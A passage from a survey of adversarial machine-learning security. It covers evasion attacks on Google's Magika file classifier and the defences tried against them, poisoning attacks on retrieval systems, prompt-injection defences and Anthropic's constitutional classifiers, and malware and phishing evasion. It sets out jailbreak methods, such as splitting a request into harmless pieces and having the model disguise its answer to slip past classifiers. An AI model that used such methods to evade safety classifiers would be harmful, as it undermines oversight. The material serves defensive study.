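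Most of the test files were probably harmless too, because Fratantonio and colleagues, who collected them, left out any from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, that an antivirus program had flagged. This is a limited concern, because Magika classifies files by type, not by whether they are malicious. But Nasr and colleagues tested only the files in their Gmail demonstration to confirm that malicious behaviour survived the changes. For the rest, they relied on having changed only bytes that should make no difference.

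### One PDF sent through Gmail

For the demonstration, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. They altered it to mislead both Magika and traditional file-type tools, and removed the .pdf extension. When they emailed it to a second account of their own, Gmail delivered it.

They had to remove the file's extension because Gmail checks extensions as well as using Magika. It refuses files ending in .exe and seems to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker because the recipient's computer may not open it in the right program. Their file opened correctly in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename the file.

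The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate for Gmail as a whole. Nasr and colleagues imply that Gmail would have blocked the PDF without the changes aimed at Magika, but they report no result for that version. The comparison would have been useful because antivirus scanners had already missed this PDF. The researchers published their defence code but withheld the attack code to keep it out of real malware campaigns.

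### Defences that failed against many substitute models

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool, though not impossible, that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. In their threat model, Google keeps the production model private, so the attacker has to use a transfer attack. The attacker knows the network's design and how Google trained it, and can collect similar data. To simulate this attacker, the researchers gathered 20 million files and trained substitute models on them.

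The table gives the result of the strongest transfer attack they tried on each defence.

| Defence | Result of the attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained private model | Nearly as successful as with full access | About the same |
| Different network design | More successful with many varied substitutes, but not certain to work | About the same |
| Secret choice of which bytes to read | Over 90% success | About the same |
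| Adversarial training | Near 100% success once the attack exceeds the training budget | 97% with a 10-byte budget, below 90% with 15 |
| Public model trained to have different gradients | Far fewer bytes needed for 90% success as substitutes increase | About the same |
| Scrambling with a secret key | About 20% success with 50 changed bytes | Slightly lower, no figure stated |

The simplest defence is to retrain the same network from different random starting values and keep the new version private. An attack built on one substitute network succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with at least 90% for a white-box attack, which has full access to the network. But the attacker can train several substitutes and look for a change that fools them all. Such a change is more likely to exploit something that every version of the network has learned. Even one extra substitute helped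 noticeably, and with many, the attack worked almost as well as the white-box attack.

Retraining takes little computing power for either the defender or the attacker. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and an attacker can train substitute models on the same kind of machine.

Changing the network's design made a single substitute less useful again. The attacker responded by training substitutes that varied in the number and size of their layers and were all at least 95% accurate.

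The third defence hides which bytes the private model reads. The model still takes 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file, but the defence shifts each part by a secret distance of up to a few hundred bytes. An attack built on a single substitute model may then change bytes that the private model never reads. Nasr and colleagues overcame this with up to 4,096 substitutes, each using different shifts. They also ran an adaptive attack that first sent test files to the target and used its outputs to narrow down the shifts, which reduced the number of substitutes needed.

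Another defence changes the public model instead of the private one. Transfer attacks work when two models have similar gradients, because a change that misleads one then tends to mislead the other. Following an idea from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, the researchers trained the public model for a further ten rounds to minimise:

ordinary loss + λ · *C*

*C* is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the public and private models, and λ sets its weight. *C* is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The extra training barely affected the public model's accuracy and made attacks built on that model less successful. But an attacker who knew about the method could train their own substitute models the same way, and with enough of them the attack became more successful again.

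### What adversarial training cost

Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained the private model on altered files that they generated by attacking the public model. They tried budgets of 5, 10 and 15 bytes. The private model resisted small changes, but attacks that exceeded the training budget almost always succeeded.

This limit is a bigger problem for files than for images. Someone may notice a heavily altered picture, but nobody sees a changed comment inside a PDF, so an attacker can easily change 20 bytes instead of 10. The defender would need a much larger budget, and accuracy was already below 90% at 15 bytes.

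Adversarial training with even the 10-byte budget lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, which triples the number of errors. Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, and a two-point drop would mean two billion more wrong labels for every 100 billion files. This is a rough estimate, because the test set has equal numbers of every file type and real mail doesn't. Nasr and colleagues didn't pursue adversarial training further, partly because it lowered accuracy and partly because an attacker could train substitutes in the same way.

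### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Google adopted also changes what the private model reads, but in far too many possible ways for an attacker to try them all. It uses part of AES, a standard encryption method:

1. Divide the 1,536 bytes from the file into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. Scramble each block with one round of AES, using a secret key.
3. Give the scrambled blocks to the classifier, which Google has trained on files scrambled with the same key.

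A round of AES replaces each byte according to a fixed table, rearranges the bytes within the block, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with the key. Changing one byte of the input changes four bytes of the output after one standard round and all 16 after two.

*An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that standard AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. After ten rounds, two blocks that differed in only one byte would look unrelated, so the classifier could hardly learn what PDFs have in common. After one round, each group of four output bytes still depends on only four input bytes, so a pattern that recurs in PDFs also recurs in the scrambled version, where the classifier can learn it. Nasr and colleagues also tried a mode of AES in which each block depends on the blocks before it. Accuracy fell sharply, presumably because one unusual byte near the start of a file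 changes everything after it.

The key makes substitute models less useful because two models with different keys learn from differently scrambled bytes, so there is no particular reason to expect a change that misleads one to mislead the other. An attacker could cover a useful share of the possible shifts, but can't do the same for the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys.

To test this, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. These changes fooled the private model only about 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. A white-box attack on the undefended model succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes.

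If each substitute took as long to train as the original Magika, training all 512 would take one machine almost ten years, or 100 machines about five weeks. Attackers could probably use shorter training runs, because Magika was already very accurate early in its training. The comparison with the other defences is somewhat uneven, because the researchers used up to 4,096 substitutes against the secret shifts but don't report results for that many against the key.

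Some of the 20% may be unrelated to the substitutes, because changing many bytes at random can also fool the defended model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the public model gives an attacker no advantage against a private model with this defence. That would be right if random changes worked equally well, but the paper doesn't directly compare the two success rates at 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues also accept that attacks built on quite different models might still transfer.

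The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, while Magika takes about 5.8 milliseconds to classify one. For 100 billion files, the scrambling adds at most 28 hours of processor time.

The effect on accuracy is less clear, because Nasr and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of AES rounds but state no percentages. They write that one round doesn't heavily affect the model's usefulness, but that further rounds cause a significant drop. At Gmail's scale, a loss of half a percentage point would mean 500 million more errors per 100 billion files. Anyone who wants to copy this defence should first measure the loss on their own files.

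### What happens if the key leaks

This use of AES isn't as strong as real encryption. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* describes recent work by Nasr and Carlini on that version, and even that attack is impractical, but the single round used here is far weaker. Someone who saw a few blocks before and after scrambling could probably work out the key. The defence relies on attackers never seeing the scrambled bytes, and someone who sends a file through Gmail learns only whether the message arrives.

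An attacker who steals the key but not the model can train substitute models with it. The defence should then be no stronger than an ordinary private model, which fails against a large enough set of substitutes. An attacker who also steals the parameters can run a white-box attack. Google could respond by choosing a new key, but it would have to retrain the model, because the old one works only on blocks scrambled with the old key. This is slower than changing a password but easier than replacing a secret design, and the method itself can be public.

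Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that even if the key stays secret, an attacker who can test enough altered files on the real system may still succeed. Their white-box attack improved as it tried more candidate changes at each step, up to about 8,000. Doing the same through Gmail would take thousands of emails per step, which Google might notice. The researchers didn't test how many queries a real attack would need, or whether Gmail's responses could reveal anything about the key.

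They also admit that the number of changed bytes is a weak measure of an attacker's effort. Once an attacker has a program that changes 13 bytes, changing 50 or 500 may take little extra work. The 20% result is therefore more reliable for comparing defences than for predicting how much effort an attack would take.

### Whether to publish a security model's weights

Publishing Magika's parameters, or weights, had clear benefits. The Decoder's *Google Magika is an accurate and fast AI-based open source file type* reports that Google wanted to help other software identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Magika was being downloaded over a million times a month. Nasr and colleagues say that open models also let security researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study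 is weak evidence for this, because they were Google employees and could have had access to the model anyway.

Publication made the white-box attack possible, which is the main argument against it. But keeping the weights secret would not have been enough, because an attacker who knew the design and had similar data could still have trained substitutes, as the tests of the retrained private model showed. To prevent this, Google would have had to hide much more than the weights, and outsiders would have lost most of the benefits of publication.

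Google's solution was to publish one model and use another in Gmail. This protects Gmail, but not the people who use the public version. For example, pkg.go.dev's *magika-go* (2026) describes an independent program with the public model built in, and anyone can run a white-box attack on that model. Adding the scrambling to the public version wouldn't help, because the key would have to come with it. Other operators can take the published defence code and train a private model with their own key, but they have to collect the training files themselves because Google's are proprietary.

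A private production model is also harder for outsiders to check. Researchers can train their own keyed version and attack it, which would test the method but not the model in Gmail. No independent re-test seems to have appeared.

Google has since released Magika 1.0, which recognises more than 200 file types. The attack and defence results come from an earlier version with 113 types, so they may not hold exactly for newer ones. Google mentions neither the attack nor the defence in its announcement or in the project's documentation, Google's *Magika*. Many users haven't upgraded. The download statistics in pepy.tech's *magika* list a test release of version 2.0, but about 70% of downloads in the latest quarter were of version 0.6.3, which is older than 1.0. These counts include automated downloads.

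Users can at least check that their copy is genuine. According to NewReleases' *google/magika cli/v1.1.0*, the files in that release come with signed attestations, which anyone can compare with Google's repository.

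## Combining several defences

Magika is one of several checks that Gmail runs on an attachment. Many other operators also combine defences, hoping an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. How much this helps depends on whether the defences fail on the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 20% of attacks, and any one of them can block an input. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is:

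0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that one attack in ten gets past all three layers for a shared reason, such as a file format that none of them can read, while each layer still misses 20% overall. Out of 1,000 attacks, those 100 get through, and each layer also misses 100 of the other 900, or 11.1%. If these other misses are independent, only about one more attack gets past all three layers. The combined miss rate is then about 10.1%, more than twelve times the 0.8% expected if all misses were independent, although testing each layer separately would show a 20% miss rate in both cases.

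The 10% is a share of the attacks in some test set, but an attacker who discovers the shared weakness can exploit it every time.

False positives add up in the other direction. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, the system blocks 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of them. The operator can reduce this by requiring layers to agree before the system blocks anything, but more attacks then get through:

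| Rule for blocking | Attacks that get through | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer flags the input | 0.8% | 2.97% |
| At least two layers flag it | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three layers flag it | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that every layer works against the same attack. Suppose adversarial training stops 80% of evasion attacks and a source filter stops 80% of poisoning attacks. An operator who uses both still lets through 20% of each kind, not 4%, because each defence works against only one kind.

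### Three layers that read the same documents

TriShieldRAG, the defence that Mohanty and colleagues built and then broke, is a good example of a shared weakness. It protects a system that retrieves five documents for each question and has a language model answer from them. The attacker adds documents containing a false answer to the collection. TriShieldRAG has three layers:

1. A filter scores each document for suspicious features and rejects it if the score is at least 0.5.
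2. A second program ranks the remaining documents by trust, based on their source, their relevance and how well they agree with one another.
3. Three language models from different companies answer the question and vote. If they disagree, the system discards the least trusted document and retrieves again.

Mohanty and colleagues tested the three-layer defence on 100 questions, with five false documents for each, in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The fixed attack succeeded on 79% of questions without a defence and on 1% with all three layers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first filter. Every false document repeated the question word for word, which gave it a score of exactly 0.5.

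The adaptive attack left out the question and gave each false document an ordinary title. All 500 documents then passed the filter. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% when the system had no defence. On another collection, the figures were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

To see why the other two layers didn't help, Mohanty and colleagues bypassed the filter and chose how many of the five retrieved documents were false:

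| False documents out of five | Questions answered with the false claim | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The false documents support one another, so the second layer treats them as consistent. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this layer to work as long as fewer than half of the documents were false, but in this collection it began to rank false documents above true ones when only about 21% were false. The third layer could then discard a true document as the least trusted. The three models had different makers and training data, but they made the same mistake because they all read the same documents, and they agreed most when they were almost always wrong.

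The third layer can also increase model calls per question from one to six. Even without an attack, it discarded a correct document on 11 of the 100 questions because the models worded the same answer differently.

Mohanty and colleagues think an earlier defence, RobustRAG, has a sounder design. It gets a separate answer from each document and combines the answers, so one false document can corrupt only one of them. Levine and Feizi's voting method similarly protects against poisoned training data by letting each example affect only one model.

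### A cascade with a fixed limit on actions

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defence for assistants that read documents and web pages, which may contain hidden commands. The defence combines two layers that can fail with a third that comes with a proof.

In the first layer, called passivation, the language model rewrites each less trusted text as plain factual statements without commands. The second layer, the wrapper, labels each text with its level of trust and marks its boundaries with a random code that an attacker can't guess. Both layers depend on the same model, but Shkolnikov found that they fail on different attacks and work better together than alone.

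He tested them on Gemma 4 26B, an unmodified language model, using attacks he had kept out of the tuning process. The two layers raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered the quality of its ordinary answers by about 4%. With the layers in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 13% of the time, about twice the 6% rate in the fixed test. This is a much better result than TriShieldRAG's, but it comes from one researcher's test of his own defence, and a more determined attacker might do better.

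The third layer is ordinary program code. It labels each input by the channel it arrived through, and allows an outside action, such as sending an email, only if a sufficiently trusted channel authorises it. When the system combines several texts, the result gets the label of the least trusted one. A hidden command on a web page may still distort the assistant's answer, but it can't authorise an email. Shkolnikov proves this by checking every combination of trust levels. The proof assumes that the operator assigns each input to the right channel and that nobody has tampered with the code.

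This layer doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it still works when the other two fail. The provenance-aware transformer also labels text by origin, but it applies the labels inside the model, where a carefully written text might outweigh them. Shkolnikov's code runs outside the model and isn't affected by wording. But it doesn't protect against false statements, so it wouldn't stop the attack on TriShieldRAG. The cascade also needs up to three extra runs of the model for each request.

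### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has tested layered defences on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to a language model that already refuses many dangerous requests. They wanted to stop users from getting around those refusals with prompts called jailbreaks when asking about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A language model generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

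The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One person's apparent success was due to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

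The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and tested it automatically. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing. These low overheads apply to the more practical version, not to the prototype.

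Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that worked because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces to get past the first, then tell the model to disguise its answer to get past the second. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and another to 49%.

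Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. They also tried a two-stage version, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The table shows how many attacks got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

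| System | Successful attacks found | Queries by testers | Per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | about 0.28 |

The difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. If the two systems were equally robust and each query had the same chance of success, a gap this large in the new system's favour would appear about a quarter of the time. However, the time testers needed also favours the new system. They found four attacks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each, but only one that did so for the new system, after 100 hours.

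The two-stage design saves computing because only about 10% of exchanges reach the larger classifier. The small one needs a third as much computing, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the larger classifier on everything would take. The rest of the saving came from more efficient models and software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first step rejected most of the candidates.

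A cascade like this keeps refusals low, because the system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. But the second stage doesn't catch more attacks, because an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches it. Nobody in the paid testing programme found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find attacks that worked across the questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

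The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces, so it needs almost no extra computation. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. In tests on fixed attacks, the two seemed to detect different signs of an attack, probably because the classifier analyses the text while the probe uses the model's internal response to it.

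Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It needs less than a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier for the whole exchange needs, and roughly 1/27 of what the original pair needs. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. They didn't have the model's parameters, so they couldn't attack the probe using gradients, the method Vashagh and Razavi-Far used against a detector that reads activations. Anthropic designed the system and ran the tests, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

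### Cleaning the data before adversarial training

SecureLearn combines two defences during training. Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, designed it to protect many kinds of classifier from poisoning. It has three steps:

1. Compare each example with its seven nearest neighbours, and give it their most common label if at least 40% of them agree.
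2. Remove examples that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. Add slightly altered copies of examples near the boundary between classes, changing the features that matter most to the model, and train on everything.

Ordinary adversarial training needs gradients, which models such as decision trees don't have. The third step uses the importance of each feature instead.

Paracha tested SecureLearn on four kinds of model, using MNIST, a similar set of digits from postal addresses, and measurements of 150 flowers. Three attacks poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data. The small neural networks did best, with an average recall of about 97% or higher across the classes. With 20% of the MNIST training data poisoned, decision trees had a recall of only 77% to 78%. Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, did worst, with a recall of about 57% on MNIST. It classifies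 images poorly even without poisoning, so the attacks may not be the main reason for its low recall.

Paracha reports that accuracy never fell below 90% and that the gain in robustness lowered accuracy by an average of 3%. But MNIST has about equally many images of each digit, so a recall of 57% means that the model labels roughly 57% of images correctly. The 90% figure makes sense only if accuracy also counts, for each digit, the images that the model correctly identified as not being that digit. By that measure, a model that gets 43% of images wrong scores about 91%, and one that guesses at random scores 82%. If the 3% drop uses the same measure, ordinary accuracy on the ten digits could have fallen by as much as 15 points.

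The thesis also reports that SecureLearn beat two earlier filters, but the random forest results for one filter are identical on the flowers and on MNIST, probably because of a copying error. None of the attacks was designed to get past SecureLearn. An attacker who knew about the first step could place poisoned examples close together so that they vote for one another's false labels, much as Koh and colleagues did to defeat a nearest-neighbour filter.

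In a separate experiment, Paracha tested whether ordinary adversarial training protects against poisoning. She trained models for diagnosing skin cancer on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method and poisoned 10% of the data with false labels. Adversarial training made a neural network more resistant but didn't protect a support vector machine or a random forest.

The poisoned images had no trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how adversarial training affects backdoors. Adversarial training might make backdoors easier to plant, because it teaches a model to rely on strong features, and a conspicuous trigger that always appears with the attacker's label is a strong feature. Testing this conjecture would require comparing the same backdoor in models with and without adversarial training.

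### When one defence undoes another

Filters that remove unusual examples can also remove examples of people or things that are just rare. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the conflict between such filters and group robustness methods, which try to improve accuracy on groups with few training examples. In one of their two datasets, most water birds are pictured against water, and a model often misclassifies the few pictured on land. Blond men are a rare group in the other dataset.

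Just Train Twice, one of the group robustness methods, first trains a simple model and records which training examples it gets wrong. It then repeats those examples many times in the data for a second model. This helps the rare groups, but the first model also gets most poisoned examples wrong. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding images with a trigger and a false label, which made up 1% of the training data. The table shows how much of each group the methods selected for extra weight:

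| Method and data | Poisoned images | Rarest group | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, birds | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| Just Train Twice, faces | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, birds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

GEORGE, the other method, looks for small clusters of similar examples instead of errors, but it selected the poisoned examples just as reliably. Giving them extra weight made the attacks much stronger, raising the success rate from 0% to over 97% in the most extreme case.

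The opposite problem occurs with poisoning filters. The researchers tested EPIc, which removes examples whose effect on training is unlike that of any others. Examples from rare groups also stand out in this way. In one experiment, accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41% when the defence removed the rare examples. Such a drop may barely change overall accuracy, as with the trucks in Dahme's experiment.

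Combining a filter with a group robustness method didn't solve the problem. A filter strict enough to stop the attack removed so many rare examples that too few remained for the group robustness method. A more lenient filter left poison in the data, which the group robustness method then amplified. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no rule based only on how hard an example is to learn can distinguish poisoned examples from rare ones.

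Source records could help the operator judge whether unusual data is part of an attack. Fifty unusual pictures from fifty established photographers are less suspicious than fifty from one new account. But the operator would need to check the records before filtering the data, and an honest supplier who specialises in a rare group could still look like an attacker.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

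The cheapest extra layer may not involve machine learning at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued in 2025 that most companies should change the system around a model before they pay for a robust one. They make much the same break-even comparison as the earlier one for CIFAR-10 models, but assume that attacks don't reduce the robust model's accuracy at all. If the ordinary model has accuracy *A*, the robust one loses *z* of it and a share *p* of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if:

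*z* < *A* × *p*

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and an ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs but wrong on every attacked one. A robust model that is equally accurate on clean and attacked inputs must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it, so it can lose at most 0.95 points. Equal accuracy is an optimistic assumption, since the robust models tested on CIFAR-10 still fail on many attacked images. But if an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points and still be worthwhile.

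Raff and colleagues also say that adversarial training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model. That seems too high for the usual method, which takes about eleven times as much with ten PGD steps.

They recommend several cheaper measures, including signatures on the training examples and their labels. Requiring a credit card or security key to use the model makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. Handwritten rules can block inputs that the model would accept, and regular retraining can make an attack obsolete before the attacker gets much use from it.

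They also suggest estimating *p* by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. If reviewers check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 inputs is an attack, provided that the reviewers would recognise one.

Raff and colleagues then apply this reasoning to eight published cases:

| Case | What happened | What they conclude |
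|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | The product contained text strings that made malware look harmless | A robust model was one of the few workable remedies |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Information in email headers let attackers build a copy and a transfer attack | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed a face check with stolen photos and fake videos, and took $77 million | Register people in person and give them signing keys |
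| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Keep the original data offline, and then also use a robust model |
| Hat with a printed pattern | The pattern hid the wearer from face recognition | A person would notice it |
| Voice login | A sound played during speech fooled the system | Accept only registered devices |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a model by sending it sentences | Copying every language pair would take too much work |
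| Web search | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | No remedy seemed necessary |

The cases support the argument that ordinary security measures are often enough, but Raff and colleagues chose the remedies afterwards and didn't test them. They also relied partly on their own judgement to rate how likely each kind of attack is. They put the probability of poisoning close to zero, whereas Gmail faced at least four large poisoning attempts within a few months. They cite work in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues did far better against private versions of Magika once they had trained enough substitute models.

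Raff and colleagues accept that their advice has limits. An operator needs a robust model when attackers can study the product on their own computers, as with antivirus software, or when intruders have already stolen the model or its data. They also recommend robust models for the riskiest uses at banks, governments and companies whose models many others build on. In their view, other companies should plan for robustness in the long term, because attackers will turn to the model once the easier routes are closed. Some of the cheaper measures also don't suit every service. A mail provider, for example, can't ask every sender for a credit card.

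An operator could both sign training data and test a model against attacks, but none of these studies measures adversarial testing and provenance records together on one deployed classifier. To find out what each defence contributes, an operator would have to compare four versions of the same system (with neither defence, with each one alone and with both) under the same evasion and poisoning attacks. The operator would also have to record clean accuracy, false alarms and computing resources used for each version.

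## What simulated attacks leave out

Even a four-way comparison like that would rely on attacks the testers invented or copied from other researchers. Real attackers have to produce files, web pages or messages that work, and get them past every part of a system cheaply enough to make a profit. They may also use methods the testers never considered. A simulation can therefore overstate the danger of an attack, or make a defence look stronger than it is.

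### From a list of numbers to a working app

A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and classifies that. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, has one feature for each permission, web address or other component that an app might contain. Each feature is 1 if the app contains that component and 0 if not. An attacker can calculate which zeros to turn into ones, but then has to build an app that has those features and still works as intended.

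Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe four constraints on a real attack:

- The attacker needs a practical way to make the change, such as adding code.
- The altered app must still do what the attacker wants.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

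An earlier attack on Android detectors failed the last of these tests. It added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but a simple program could find and remove the permissions the app never used.

Changing one feature often changes others too. If an attacker calculates a change δ to an app's feature vector *x*, the real modified app has the features *x* + δ + η, where η is the side effects. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0. In simulation, adding two features with weights of −0.7 and −0.5 lowers the score to −0.2, and the attack succeeds. But the code for one of them also needs a permission with a weight of 0.4, so the real app scores 0.2 and the detector still flags it.

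Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful change to the feature vector is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient. It is sufficient if the attacker knows how to set every feature to any permitted value, as they can with the pixels of a digital image. Tests on images therefore avoid a difficulty that attackers face with software.

The difficulty didn't protect DREBIN, however. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They put each piece behind a condition that is never true, but that automated analysis can't easily recognise as false, so the new code changes the app's features without ever running. Before the attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps. Every altered version that the researchers' software managed to build got past it, and each usually took less than 100 seconds to produce.

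This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software crashed, so it doesn't cover all 5,330 apps. The attacker also knew the detector's parameters and training data. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps would install and start, but couldn't test everything each app might do.

### Budgets that don't limit the attacker

The same experiment included Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN designed to make attackers change more features. It was more robust by the usual measure, the number of changed features. But one piece of copied code can change many features at once, so the additional changes took the attacker little extra effort. Again, every altered app the software could build evaded detection. Most of these apps also stayed within the normal range for harmless apps on measures such as size. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection.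 Sec-SVM also caught only 4,108 of the malicious test apps before any attack, although the two detectors may have had different false-positive rates.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises a broader doubt about the usual robustness test, in which the attacker modifies images from a test set. According to the paper, it is unclear how this threat model applies to deployed vision systems or to other kinds of data.

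Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, show how much a simulated attack can miss when it is limited to small changes. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven research detectors in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. One of them, Phishpedia, finds the logo in a screenshot and compares it with a list of known logos. It flags the page if the logo belongs to a known brand but the web address doesn't. PhishIntention works similarly but also looks for a login form, so it flags fewer pages.

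For one test, Ji and colleagues paired screenshots of 110 brands' real websites with misspelt addresses such as faceb00k.com, then altered the logos. The table shows the share of these fake sites that each detector caught.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Subtle changes calculated with PGD | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Capitals swapped with small letters | 35.6% | 11.1% |
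| Different font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

A tester who tried only PGD would have concluded that Phishpedia loses about 9 percentage points under attack. It loses 56 points when an attacker removes the logo, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A page without a logo may fool fewer people, but a page with a different font would probably fool almost as many.

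Ji and colleagues also studied 451,514 real phishing pages they had collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They examined 1,000 pages that Phishpedia had missed and found that 736 differed visibly from the brand's current design. The most common difference, in 194 cases, was an outdated logo. Many of these pages may not be deliberate attempts at evasion, since a criminal who reuses an old copy of a website also reuses its old logo.

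In most of the other 264 cases, Phishpedia found a convincing logo but scored it as too different from the known ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be adjusting logos to stay below Phishpedia's threshold. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a page with a known logo and a wrong address normally escapes detection only if its score is below the threshold.

Detectors also fail when nobody is attacking them. Phishpedia caught 88.0% of phishing pages that imitated brands on its list, but only 70.5% when Ji and colleagues included other brands. It also wrongly flagged 16.2% of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate websites. A robustness test on brands on the list would have missed both problems.

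### Fooling a model without defeating the system

Apps that fooled DREBIN would not necessarily get past a scanner that runs each app and watches its behaviour, because the added code never runs. Testers who attack only a classifier can't tell how many of their successful attacks would also get past the other checks. The Gmail demonstration was more informative because the altered PDF had to pass through the whole mail system.

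*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector as an example of a system that is hard to attack through one model. It has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to learn from the responses. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its decision, so an attacker may not find out which message triggered the decision, or even that a classifier was involved.

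These obstacles would greatly slow a query attack that works in a laboratory. But the paper that describes them has a co-author at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and gives no success rate for attacks on the whole system.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved gradients or the kind of adversarial examples that researchers study.

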